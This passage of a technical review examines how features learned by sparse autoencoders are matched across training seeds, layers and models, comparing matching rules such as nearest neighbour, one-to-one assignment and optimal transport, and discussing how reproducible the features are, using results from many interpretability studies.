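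Later layers can also bring two changes closer together. Six of the eight pairs failed at the layer but passed at the output. In one of them, from DINOv2 layer 6, the error fell from 0.267 at the layer to 0.174 at the output.

### From image models to language models

The formula for the layer error follows from algebra, so it also holds for language models. Li's pass rates may differ there because they depend on how many close matches two dictionaries have, which varies widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features in its language-model dictionaries had a unique match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in another seed. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of features were shared across seeds in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 GPT-2 dictionaries and found that an average feature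 reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though its matching rule lets several features share a partner. If weak matches fail in language models as they did in Li's settings, almost no ablations could carry over between the dictionaries in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*.

The type of SAE accounts for part of this variation. Li trained with a penalty on total activation, which tends to give more reproducible features than a TopK rule. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs for SAEs trained with such a penalty, compared with 52% for TopK SAEs. The two types had similar numbers of features firing per token (62 and 64), but the TopK SAEs explained more of the variance (89% against 83%). Pass rates in a study of TopK SAEs would probably be lower than Li's.

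Li's training sets were also small. The 4,000 training images supply about a million DINOv2 tokens, so the SAEs saw each token about 80 times, whereas the GPT-2 dictionaries trained on a billion tokens. Longer training doesn't necessarily mean more passes over the same data. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training raises agreement between decoders, but agreement in activations and function lags behind. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that matching by encoder rows and by decoder directions can pair largely the same features even when few are closely aligned. Agreement on the pairs is therefore weak evidence that the paired features have the same effect.

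The layer error also matched the output error less closely when more layers followed the edit. In the two layer 11 settings, where only one layer followed, the rank correlations between the two errors across pairs were 0.983 and 0.984. At DINOv2 layer 6, where six layers followed, the correlation was 0.863. Researchers often edit language models near the middle, with a dozen or more layers remaining, so the layer rule could be less accurate there.

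Pass rates also give every feature the same weight, and features that fail to recur may matter less. In GPT-2, removing randomly chosen features that recur in nearly every run raised the next-token loss much more than removing four times as many that recur in almost none. The second group was larger to compensate for how rarely its features fire. Delisle and Tan's "tiles" are an exception, a few features that almost never recur but have large effects. Neither result shows that a recurring feature and its match have the same effect, because removing groups of features from one dictionary doesn't compare the effects of individual features across two.

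Evidence from other kinds of model suggests that the effect of an intervention can depend heavily on the seed. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) ran the same causal test on fifteen dictionaries. All of them beat random directions of the same length, but dictionaries with the same width and sparsity differed by up to 18.4 percentage points across seeds. *SharedSAE* (2026) avoids matching by training one dictionary for four language models. Steering with its shared features moved the models' text towards the intended concept, while random features at the same strength had almost no effect. But joint training builds in the correspondence, so this result provides little evidence about features matched after separate training.

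Li's test would need few changes to run on a language model, with the logits or final activation vectors as the output. The measure of causal similarity already exists, but Suvorikova and colleagues provide confidence intervals only for comparisons based on activations or decoder directions, and leave effects to a separate analysis. Until someone runs such a test on the dictionaries in question, a researcher who wants to reuse an ablation can compute the layer error for every candidate pair and run both ablations for the few pairs that matter.

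## Pairing features between two dictionaries

To pair features between two dictionaries, a researcher needs both similarity scores and a rule that turns them into pairs. The choice of rule matters most when a feature has two good candidates or none.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment

Suppose dictionary A has features for "Monday", Korean text and newspaper references. Dictionary B has a Korean feature and two narrow "Monday" features, one for dates and one for phrases such as "Monday morning". The narrow features have 64% and 36% of the energy of A's "Monday" feature, so their activation similarities with it are √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.36 = 0.6. Newspaper references often contain dates, so A's newspaper feature overlaps a little with B's "Monday in dates" feature.

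| | Monday in dates | Monday in phrases | Korean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Korean text | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| newspaper references | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The nearest-neighbour rule takes the highest score in each row. It pairs both "Monday" and "newspaper references" with "Monday in dates", and leaves "Monday in phrases" without a partner. Starting from B instead pairs both narrow features with the broad "Monday" feature. The result therefore depends on which dictionary the researcher starts from, and only starting from B shows that "Monday" splits into two features.

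One-to-one assignment gives every feature a different partner and maximises the total score. Pairing "Monday" with "Monday in dates" leaves "Monday in phrases" for the newspaper feature, for a total of 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.80. Swapping those two partners raises the total to 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.95 = 1.85, the highest of any assignment. "Monday" therefore loses its best match because the newspaper feature needs a partner, even though it has no real counterpart. At a threshold of 0.7, nearest neighbours find two of A's three features in B, while one-to-one assignment finds only the Korean one. Setting all scores below 0.5 to zero before the assignment would prevent the swap.

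The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possible one, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that it took a few hours on a multi-core processor for dictionaries of 65,536 features.

In trained dictionaries of equal width, nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment rarely produce different pairs. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbour, and that switching rules left the share of recurring features essentially unchanged. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a 97.8% overlap between the sets of features matched under the two rules. The choice of rule matters more when the widths differ. If one dictionary has 1,536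 features and the other has 768, one-to-one assignment leaves at least half of the wider dictionary unpaired, even if every feature in it has a close match in the narrower one.

### Dividing a feature among several partners

Soft matching, described earlier, uses optimal transport and can divide a feature's weight among several partners, but it gives every feature in a dictionary the same weight. When the two dictionaries have the same number of features, it reduces to one-to-one assignment, so the "Monday" feature in the example would still not be paired with its best match.

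Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its share of the dictionary's activation energy:

aⱼ = E[hⱼ²] / Σₗ E[hₗ²]

The weights bₖ in the second dictionary have the same form. The cost of moving one unit of weight from feature j to feature k is cⱼₖ = 2(1 − sⱼₖ), where sⱼₖ is their activation similarity. A transport plan lists the weight Pⱼₖ moved from each feature j to each feature k. The plan must minimise the total cost Σ Pⱼₖ cⱼₖ while moving exactly aⱼ out of each feature j and exactly bₖ into each feature k.

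In the example, let A's features have 50%, 40% and 10% of its energy, and B's have 32%, 18% and 50%. The cheapest plan is then:

| | Monday in dates (32%) | Monday in phrases (18%) | Korean text (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (50%) | 32% | 18% | 0 |
| Korean text (40%) | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| newspaper references (10%) | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The transport plan assigns 64% of the "Monday" feature's weight to one narrow feature and 36% to the other, matching how the split divided its energy. It assigns the newspaper feature's weight to the Korean feature, although their similarity is only 0.05. A transport plan must assign all the weight, just as a one-to-one assignment must pair every feature, so a researcher should check the similarity behind a large entry before treating it as a match.

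The total cost is about 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 2. The newspaper feature accounts for 38% of it but has only 10% of the weight. The split accounts for another 54%, although the two narrow features together do exactly what the broad one does. The plan describes a split well, but the split raises the cost as a disagreement would.

Transport can also reveal absorption, which a list of best matches hides. Suppose two dictionaries each have a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature, and in the second dictionary "short" has absorbed a fifth of the S feature's energy. Nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment both pair the two S features but don't show the absorption. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the optimal plan sends 80% of the first S feature's weight to its counterpart and 20% to the second dictionary's "short". The proof assumes that the general and specific features fire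 in constant proportion where they overlap, and it covers only these four features. In a full dictionary, thousands of other features could also receive some of that weight.

### Smoothing the plan

Suvorikova and colleagues add a penalty, ε Σ Pⱼₖ ln(Pⱼₖ / aⱼbₖ), which favours plans that spread weight widely. It makes the plan unique and lets it change smoothly with the data, which they need for their confidence intervals. But it also gives features extra partners. The table shows how much the choice of ε matters for their five 64-feature dictionaries. The number of partners is an effective count, so partners that receive very little of a feature's weight add little to it.

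| ε | Weight that stays on the same feature when a dictionary is compared with itself | Weight sent to the main partner in another seed | Partners per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 67% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 52% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 69% | 24% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 21% | 13% | 39.3 |

Comparing a dictionary with itself checks the effect of smoothing, because any weight that moves from one feature to another must be due to the smoothing. An ε that passes this check in one model may fail it in another. At ε = 0.10, between 77% and 81% of the weight stayed on the same feature for GPT-2 dictionaries, but only 28% to 29% did for Pythia-160M. A long list of partners in the Pythia plans is therefore weak evidence of splitting.

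At the same setting, one pair of features in the small dictionaries shows why a match needs two percentages. Both features respond mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, the feature from one seed sends 98.75% of its weight to the feature from the other seed, but that makes up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. The second feature has about 1.8 times as much weight, and the rest of it comes from other features in the first dictionary.

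These percentages also depend on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues tested 120 of them for a difference between the animal and family passages, and 91 differed significantly after correcting for the number of tests. In six settings with larger models, between 55 and 73 of 120 differed significantly. The similarity of two whole dictionaries can stay nearly constant between topics while the pairings between their features change.

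### What energy weights change

Without smoothing, the small dictionaries had an average activation similarity of 0.57 on both topics with all features weighted equally. Weighting features by energy raised it to 0.654 on the animal passages and 0.644 on the family passages. The features with the most energy recur better than the rest, so giving them more weight makes the dictionaries look more alike.

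In larger dictionaries, energy weights concentrate on very few features. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted each dictionary's features by their energy on neutral texts and split them into groups with the first 50% of the energy, the next 40% and the last 10%. In GPT-2, the first group contained only 6 to 11 features, out of 3,072 or 6,144. These features fired in most documents, often on punctuation and common function words.

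Across six combinations of model and width, the top group accounted for only 16% to 29% of the transport cost, while the group with the last 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40%. Most of a dictionary's features have little energy, so this last group matters a great deal for transferring labels, even though an energy-weighted average gives it little weight. The ranges have no confidence intervals. They also use ε = 0.10, so part of the transport cost comes from smoothing, particularly in Pythia.

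High-energy features also aren't always important. Two features with large contributions that cancel each other both get large weights, as happens with features that rebuild a dominant component of the activations. But equal weights make a feature that fires once in a million tokens count as much as one that fires in every sentence. Reporting both scores, or a separate score for each energy group, shows which features account for the disagreement.

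### How many features recur across seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as shared only if encoder matching and decoder matching agreed. By this rule, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B dictionary.

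They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia model. The share of features with no counterpart in any other run fell from 58% with two seeds to about 35% with nine. The decline was slow, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. With more seeds, some of the remaining features would presumably gain counterparts, but probably not all.

Song and colleagues pair two dictionaries one to one and report a mean absolute decoder cosine of about 0.80 across the pairs. This need not contradict the earlier result, because the mean doesn't determine how many features pass a threshold of 0.7. All the pairs could score 0.80, so that every feature passes, or half could score 1.0 and half 0.6, so that only half pass. In their experiment, with TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features for Pythia-160M, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could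 pass at 0.7.

| Study | Dictionaries | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, about 32,000 features | same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% of features |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | same rule | 30% of features |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, 16,384 features, 96 seeds | nearest decoder cosine at least 0.7 | about 75% of other runs, for an average feature |
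| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | mean absolute decoder cosine of one-to-one pairs | about 0.80 |

The pairing rule probably explains little of the difference between 42% and 75%, since nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment give almost the same matches. The stricter requirement on encoder rows may not matter much either, because features whose encoder and decoder matches disagree usually have low cosines. The remaining candidates are differences between the dictionaries in model, width and position in the network. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so their figure shows the consistency that is achievable rather than typical.

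Dictionary width has no consistent effect on how often features recur across runs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* calls a feature unstable if it recurs in at most 5% of other runs. It reports the same trend at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the unstable share rose from 6% at 16,384 features to 47% at 65,536, but at layer 4 of GPT-2 the share fell from 22% to 9% over the same range. The number of features that fire per token has a more consistent effect, at least in these two studies. Allowing more to fire improves reconstruction but makes features less likely to recur.

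Features that fire rarely also tend to match less closely. Song and colleagues grouped matched pairs by firing rate. The 127 rarest pairs, which fired no more than 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.514, compared with 0.964 for the 33 most frequent. A dictionary with many rare features therefore gets a lower average, even if its common features recur perfectly.

Studies disagree about which training method gives more reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose found that a penalty on total activation does better than a TopK rule, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK and a close variant the most consistent of seven methods. Their penalty-trained dictionaries had a large group of rarely firing features that contributed almost nothing to the average. This may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies differ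 in several other ways, so it's hard to tell how much.

### Dictionaries of different widths

When one dictionary is wider, a missing match can mean that the narrower one lacks the information. Leask and colleagues checked this for the "make sure" feature, which had no close counterpart in the narrower dictionary. On inputs where the feature fired, squared reconstruction error was higher than on other inputs by 0.589 for the narrower dictionary and by 0.293 for the wider one. The same pattern held on average across all 657 unmatched features.

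For the features that do have counterparts in the other dictionary, Leask and colleagues compare groups instead of pairs. They link two features whenever their decoder cosine exceeds a threshold, and treat every connected set as a group. They can then replace a group's narrow-dictionary features with its wide-dictionary features. By adding the unmatched features and swapping the groups, they moved step by step from a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288. Both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so it needs tuning for each model.

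Some groups contain several features from each dictionary, which no one-to-one rule can represent. Suppose a narrow dictionary has three colours and three shapes, and a wide one has a feature for each of the nine combinations. If the colour and shape directions are all at right angles and equally strong, "blue square" has a decoder cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with both "blue" and "square". Nearest-neighbour matching therefore just barely counts it as found, and identifies only one of its two components. One-to-one assignment leaves three combinations unpaired. Linking everything above 0.7 joins all 15 features into a single group, which is correct but not very informative. If all combinations are equally common, transport can split each narrow feature's weight equally among its three combinations, so "blue square" gets half its weight from "blue" and half from "square".

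Leask and colleagues looked for features that are combinations of others by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for "Einstein" from a mixture that included features for scientists, famous people and Germany. These mixtures explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't account for a large part of a typical feature. Given descriptions of a mixture's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

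### Whether unmatched features are artefacts

Researchers disagree about what low overlap between seeds means. Paulo and Belrose note that SAE training has many local optima and conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. On this view, many unmatched features are artefacts of a particular run. Alternatively, different runs may find the same structure but divide it into features differently, in which case pairing single features compares the wrong units.

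A two-dimensional example shows how the second possibility works. One run learns three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active features. But no direction in one run has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found signs in GPT-2 that unstable features, the ones that fail to recur between runs, lie in the same region every time, so which features fail to recur isn't random. The paper computed the subspace that best fits the decoder directions of one run's unstable features. That subspace fitted the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as their own best-fitting subspaces did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by direction in one run also worked about equally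 well in another.

But that region is large. The unstable features had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions occupies) of between 450 and 500, or 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A 450-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random direction, so two runs could agree fairly well on such a subspace without sharing much specific structure.

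A test on artificial data, with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, gives clearer support. Eighty of the directions were spread freely and 20 were confined to a plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The features for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although together they covered a similar subspace in each run. The test shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, but not that crowding causes most of the instability in language models. Features that rebuild a dominant component are one confirmed case of this in real models.

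In Li's ablation tests on image models, a weighted sum of all the features in a second dictionary rarely reproduced a feature that lacked a close match. This is evidence against simple splitting, but it doesn't rule out that the two dictionaries divide the same subspace differently. In the plane example, an input at 60 degrees activates the features at 0 and 120 degrees in the first run but only the one at 60 degrees in the second. Reweighting the second run's contribution can't turn it into a contribution at 0 degrees.

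Runs can also disagree when all their features are correct. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on artificial data with 80 true ones. The best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because the dictionaries had twice as many features as the data, each run learned several near-copies of the same feature, and these copies varied from run to run.

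If a dictionary is too small, each run may learn a different selection of the true features. In a test with 80 learned features and 800 true ones in 20 dimensions, the average cosine was 0.742 between learned and true features and 0.621 between runs. These figures are hard to interpret because even a random direction's best match among 800 has an absolute cosine of nearly 0.7 in 20 dimensions.

Song and colleagues also argue from a theorem that instability isn't inevitable. If two dictionaries rebuild the data perfectly with k features per input, and the data include a certain large set of combinations, the dictionaries must be the same up to order and scale. That set has 940,800 members for 16 features with 3 active at a time. Their test of this case had only 50,000 examples, but TopK dictionaries recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, so the conditions are stricter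 than necessary. Real dictionaries are far from meeting these conditions, because they leave part of every activation vector unexplained and the required set of combinations would be astronomically large.

There is also evidence that recurring features reflect something the network has learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable share collapsed. Those dictionaries could still get high explanation scores, so a good explanation doesn't show that a feature is part of the model's own computation. This weakens Paulo and Belrose's observation that many unmatched features are easy to explain. One of their unmatched features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10.

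The unstable features in GPT-2 look different from the stable ones. Among features with good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in the explanations of 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in those of 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones. Longer training removed some of the unstable features, but about 8% of the dictionary was still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

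To test whether a dictionary needs such features, the authors pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most recurrent. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary built from the least recurrent features did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. But during tuning, some of the recurring features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Those directions seem to help with reconstruction, which suggests that they are not only noise.

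The view that unstable features are artefacts therefore seems too strong for the group as a whole, because the region of activation space they occupy recurs across runs. It does seem right about many individual features, since their particular directions don't recur. Comparing subspaces is a fair way to test whether two runs represent the same region, but like any measure that ignores rotations, it can't show which feature in the second run should be given the label of a feature in the first.

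## Relating features across layers and across models

Two dictionaries for the same layer share a coordinate system, so the cosine between their directions is always meaningful. This is only partly true across layers. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever the layer doesn't cancel remains. Separately trained models have no such link, and often differ even in their number of coordinates (Pythia-70M has 512 and Pythia-160M has 768).

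### What carries over between layers

Suppose the France feature contributes (1.2, 1.6, 0) to the residual stream after layer 5, and layer 6 adds nothing along that direction. The contribution is then unchanged after layer 6, so a dictionary for layer 6 can contain a France feature with nearly the same decoder direction. A high cosine between the two decoder directions is a reasonable sign that the feature has persisted.

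*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the generated explanations of matched features in neighbouring layers. The explanations had a mean similarity of 0.682 for pairs with a very strong directional match and 0.157 for pairs with a weak one. But the strong matches were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt", so the result provides little evidence about more abstract features.

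A missing match is harder to interpret. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that, in two models of gene activity, only 2–3% of features matched a feature in the adjacent layer by decoder similarity. The network may have changed its representation that much, but two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds also fail to match on many features. Interpreting a cross-layer match rate therefore requires comparing it with a same-layer rate.

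*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) makes two comparisons. The first applies one fixed SAE to every layer and training checkpoint, and correlates each feature's activations at one layer or checkpoint with its activations at another. The second trains a separate SAE for each layer and checkpoint and correlates features between the SAEs. A fixed SAE may fit distant layers poorly, while separate SAEs can miss a persistent feature if one of them didn't learn it. If both comparisons find the same feature in two places, it is fairly safe to conclude that the feature persists.

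### Necessity and sufficiency

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, tried using decoder cosine to compare features between layers of GPT-2 small, but dropped it after unpromising early results. They worried that the organisation of the residual stream might change from layer to layer, and that comparing weights ignores the data. Instead, they recorded activations on 10 million tokens and compared features in adjacent layers by correlation, Jaccard similarity and two one-directional scores.

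Necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does, and sufficiency is how often the later one fires when the earlier one does. If a "Monday" feature in layer 5 fires on 100 tokens, and a "Monday morning" feature in layer 6 fires on 30 of them and nowhere else, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.3. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two, so it is also 1, but it doesn't show which feature is narrower.

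Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as persisting from one layer to the next if the correlation was at least 0.95. By this test, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. Other features lasted much longer. One for the word "panic" had a near-copy in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. Balcells and colleagues also searched the next layer's reconstruction error for features that had disappeared and found no sign of them. This does not settle whether several features in the next layer's dictionary together represent a feature that disappeared.

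Some groups of features resembled logic gates. A layer 2 feature for Estonia fired almost only when two layer 1 features did, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balcells and colleagues read this as an approximate AND. But high necessity shows only that the later feature rarely fires without both earlier ones, and an AND must also fire whenever both earlier ones do. For example, two broad features that fire throughout legal texts would both be necessary for a narrow feature about court evidence, yet they would often fire together without it. Testing for an AND therefore also requires measuring how often the later feature fires when both earlier ones do.

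None of these scores shows that one feature causes another. When Balcells and colleagues ablated the earlier feature in a sample of pairs, the later one changed more, on average, in pairs with higher scores. This held for all four scores, though most weakly for Jaccard. They warn that ablation can miss a cause when another earlier feature acts as a backup.

### Persisting and helping to produce

Whether a feature persists is easily confused with whether it helps produce a different one. Suppose a "Monday" feature in layer 5 writes (1, 0) to the residual stream, and layer 6 adds (0, 1) as a result, which makes "Tuesday" a more likely next word. The residual stream is now (1, 1). A dictionary for layer 6 might have one feature for "Monday" with direction (1, 0) and another for "Tuesday comes next" with direction (0, 1).

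The layer 5 feature has a decoder cosine of 1 with the later "Monday" feature, although layer 6 did nothing to produce that match. Its cosine with the "Tuesday" feature is 0, although it caused that feature to fire. Ablating the layer 5 feature stops both later features from firing, so ablation alone doesn't distinguish persistence from production either. When ablation affects a later feature, a decoder direction that matches the layer 5 feature's suggests persistence, and a different direction suggests production.

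Weights can give a rough measure of production too, if the comparison is between what the earlier feature writes and what the later one reads. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, define the coupling from feature i to feature j in the next layer as

Mⱼᵢ = wⱼ · dᵢ

where wⱼ is the later feature's encoder row and dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder direction. With ordinary SAEs this would still miss the "Tuesday" case, because the product of (0, 1) and (1, 0) is zero. But their decoders predict the next layer's activation vector, so each direction includes what the next layer typically adds. The "Monday" feature's direction would then be (0.71, 0.71), and its coupling to "Tuesday" would be 0.71.

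Kaneko and colleagues caution that the coupling isn't an exact causal contribution, since it leaves out the offsets and the TopK rule. They also train each layer's features to predict the next layer's, so strong coupling in their dictionaries partly reflects that training. A single number per pair can't represent a case where the earlier feature matters only in combination with something else.

### Triples of features in Pythia and Gemma

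Droste and colleagues looked for such combinations in Pythia-160M. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 33,024 features each: one for the residual stream after layer 7, one for the residual stream after layer 8, and one for what the feedforward part of layer 8 adds. A triple consists of a state feature s from the first, a target feature t from the second and an update feature u from the third. The search ranks triples by

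E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]

divided by the standard deviation of t's activation. Here E[t | s, u] is t's average activation on tokens where s and u both fire. If t averages 0.1 overall, 0.5 when s fires, 0.6 when u fires and 3 when both do, the expression equals 2. Adding the two separate increases to the overall average would predict only 1 for tokens where both fire, so the combination accounts for the other 2.

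The search produced 262,735 triples from 20 million tokens after filtering. Droste and colleagues tested each one on tokens where s and u both fired. They subtracted u's contribution from the layer's output, encoded the result again and measured the change in t. They counted a change of at least two standard deviations, in either direction, as strong. They also computed the decoder cosines between s and t and between u and t. For Gemma-3-4B, they used existing dictionaries and tested only the highest-ranked triples.

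| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong, both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

In Pythia, a high update-target cosine was still good evidence that the update helps produce the target. Of the 3,211 triples with a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, compared with 13.8% of the rest. This makes sense, because an update feature that writes almost exactly the target's direction will usually activate the target. But these high-cosine triples make up only 5.9% of all triples with strong effects, so a low cosine is hardly any evidence that the update doesn't help produce the target.

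Cosine did better in Gemma. The 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosines included 68.2% of the strong ones, while ranking by state-target cosine found only 13.8%. Droste and colleagues call the Gemma result weaker support and do not settle how much the Pythia figures depend on the model's size, the layer, the type of SAE and the filtering. The search keeps only a few promising triples per token, so the percentages describe those candidates, not all the transitions in the network.

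The definition of "strong" may be looser than it sounds. If the standard deviation is taken over all tokens, including those where t is inactive, it is tiny for a rare feature. A feature that fires at 1 on one token in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a 6% drop in its activation would count as strong. Triples also share features, so the 38,125 triples are not all separate relations.

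The main test doesn't show that the state feature is needed, because it ablates only the update feature. A smaller experiment ablated the state feature in 4,096 top-ranked pairs and found a strong effect on the update feature in 91.9% of them, which supports a chain from state to update to target in those cases. To show a true interaction, one would also have to ablate the update feature on tokens where the state feature is inactive and find a smaller effect.

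### Comparing the activation vectors on which features fire

To track features across more distant layers, *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each feature by a sample of activation vectors instead of its decoder direction. The method takes the 500 tokens on which the feature fires most strongly and weights each in proportion to the feature's activation, with the weights summing to one. It then looks up those tokens' activation vectors in the target layer, even if the feature comes from another layer. Each feature becomes a weighted cloud of points, and the clouds of the two features being compared lie in the same space.

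The distance between two features is the least work needed to turn one cloud into the other:

D = min over π of Σ πₚq ‖zₚ − z_q‖

πₚq is the weight moved from token p of the first feature to token q of the second, and z is the activation vector at a token. Soft matching uses the same mathematics to divide features among partners instead of moving weight between tokens. For example, if one feature fires equally on tokens at 0 and 4 on a line, and another fires only on tokens at 2, the distance between the features is 2. Comparing their averages would give 0, because both averages are 2.

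This is a looser form of co-activation. The two narrow "Monday" features never fire on the same token, but the distance between them could be small because the model represents their tokens in similar ways. But because an activation vector holds everything the model represents about a token, two features that fire equally strongly on the same tokens for different reasons have a distance of zero, even if they write in different directions.

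Cao and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, Laptev and colleagues' decoder cosine and Balagansky and colleagues' distance between decoder vectors. For 100 target features in each setting, a language model described both features in each match and then judged whether the descriptions were similar. The table gives the share of matches judged similar.

| Layers | Activation vectors | Decoder cosine | Decoder distance |
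|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The advantage over decoder cosine is large in Gemma and small in GPT-2. One likely reason is that the GPT-2 dictionaries describe the residual stream, while the Gemma dictionaries describe only what each feedforward block adds to it. One block's output doesn't automatically carry over into the next block's output, so there is less reason to expect matching directions in Gemma. The published error margins cover only repeated judgments of the same 100 features. Sampling different features would add a standard error of nearly five percentage points for the first row, so its two-point gap is weak evidence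 of a difference.

The test also somewhat favours the new method, because the descriptions and the clouds both come from the tokens on which features fire. A second test replaced target features with their matches in the reconstruction and measured the language model's loss. The two methods did almost equally well. For neighbouring layers of GPT-2, the loss was 3.775 with the new method and 3.774 with decoder cosine. So there is stronger evidence that the new method finds features with similar meanings than that it finds features with similar functions.

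Most of the gain seems to come from looking at both features in one layer, and less from the transport calculation. When Cao and colleagues compared only the average of each cloud, the results were slightly worse between neighbouring layers but better between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma (39.6% against 33.6%) and between the first and last layers of GPT-2. Even a single token per feature gave 37.6% for neighbouring Gemma layers, well above decoder cosine, and 16 tokens did about as well as 500. Comparing averages takes much less computation and is a sensible first choice.

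Another way to match distant layers is to follow matches from each layer to the next. In GPT-2, this lowered decoder cosine's success rate between layers 5 and 11 from 20.0% to 7.8%. If each of the six steps is right 66% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right about 8% of the time.

The comparison also included attribution patching, which identifies earlier features with a large estimated effect on the target. It found a similar feature only 8.6% of the time between neighbouring GPT-2 layers. A feature can help produce another without resembling it, so this low rate doesn't mean that attribution failed.

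### Pairing features from different models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether paired features are arranged alike in two models' feature spaces. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations on the same text correlated most highly with its own. They then put the decoder directions in two matrices, one per model, with paired features in matching rows, and compared the matrices using RSA and SVCCA (a form of CCA that first discards directions with little variance).

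Each row of such a matrix stood for an image in the brain studies, but here it stands for a pair of features. The pairing matches rows between the two matrices, as the shared images did for monkeys and people. Because the rows are features, a rotation changes the coordinates of the space without blending features together. Invariance to rotation is therefore an advantage, since two models have no common coordinates to preserve.

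Middle layers gave the highest scores. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the features at random. RSA was lower, at 0.195, but still above the near-zero score for random pairs. Because stretching a space changes RSA but not SVCCA, the two spaces seem more alike in the directions their features span than in the distances between those features.

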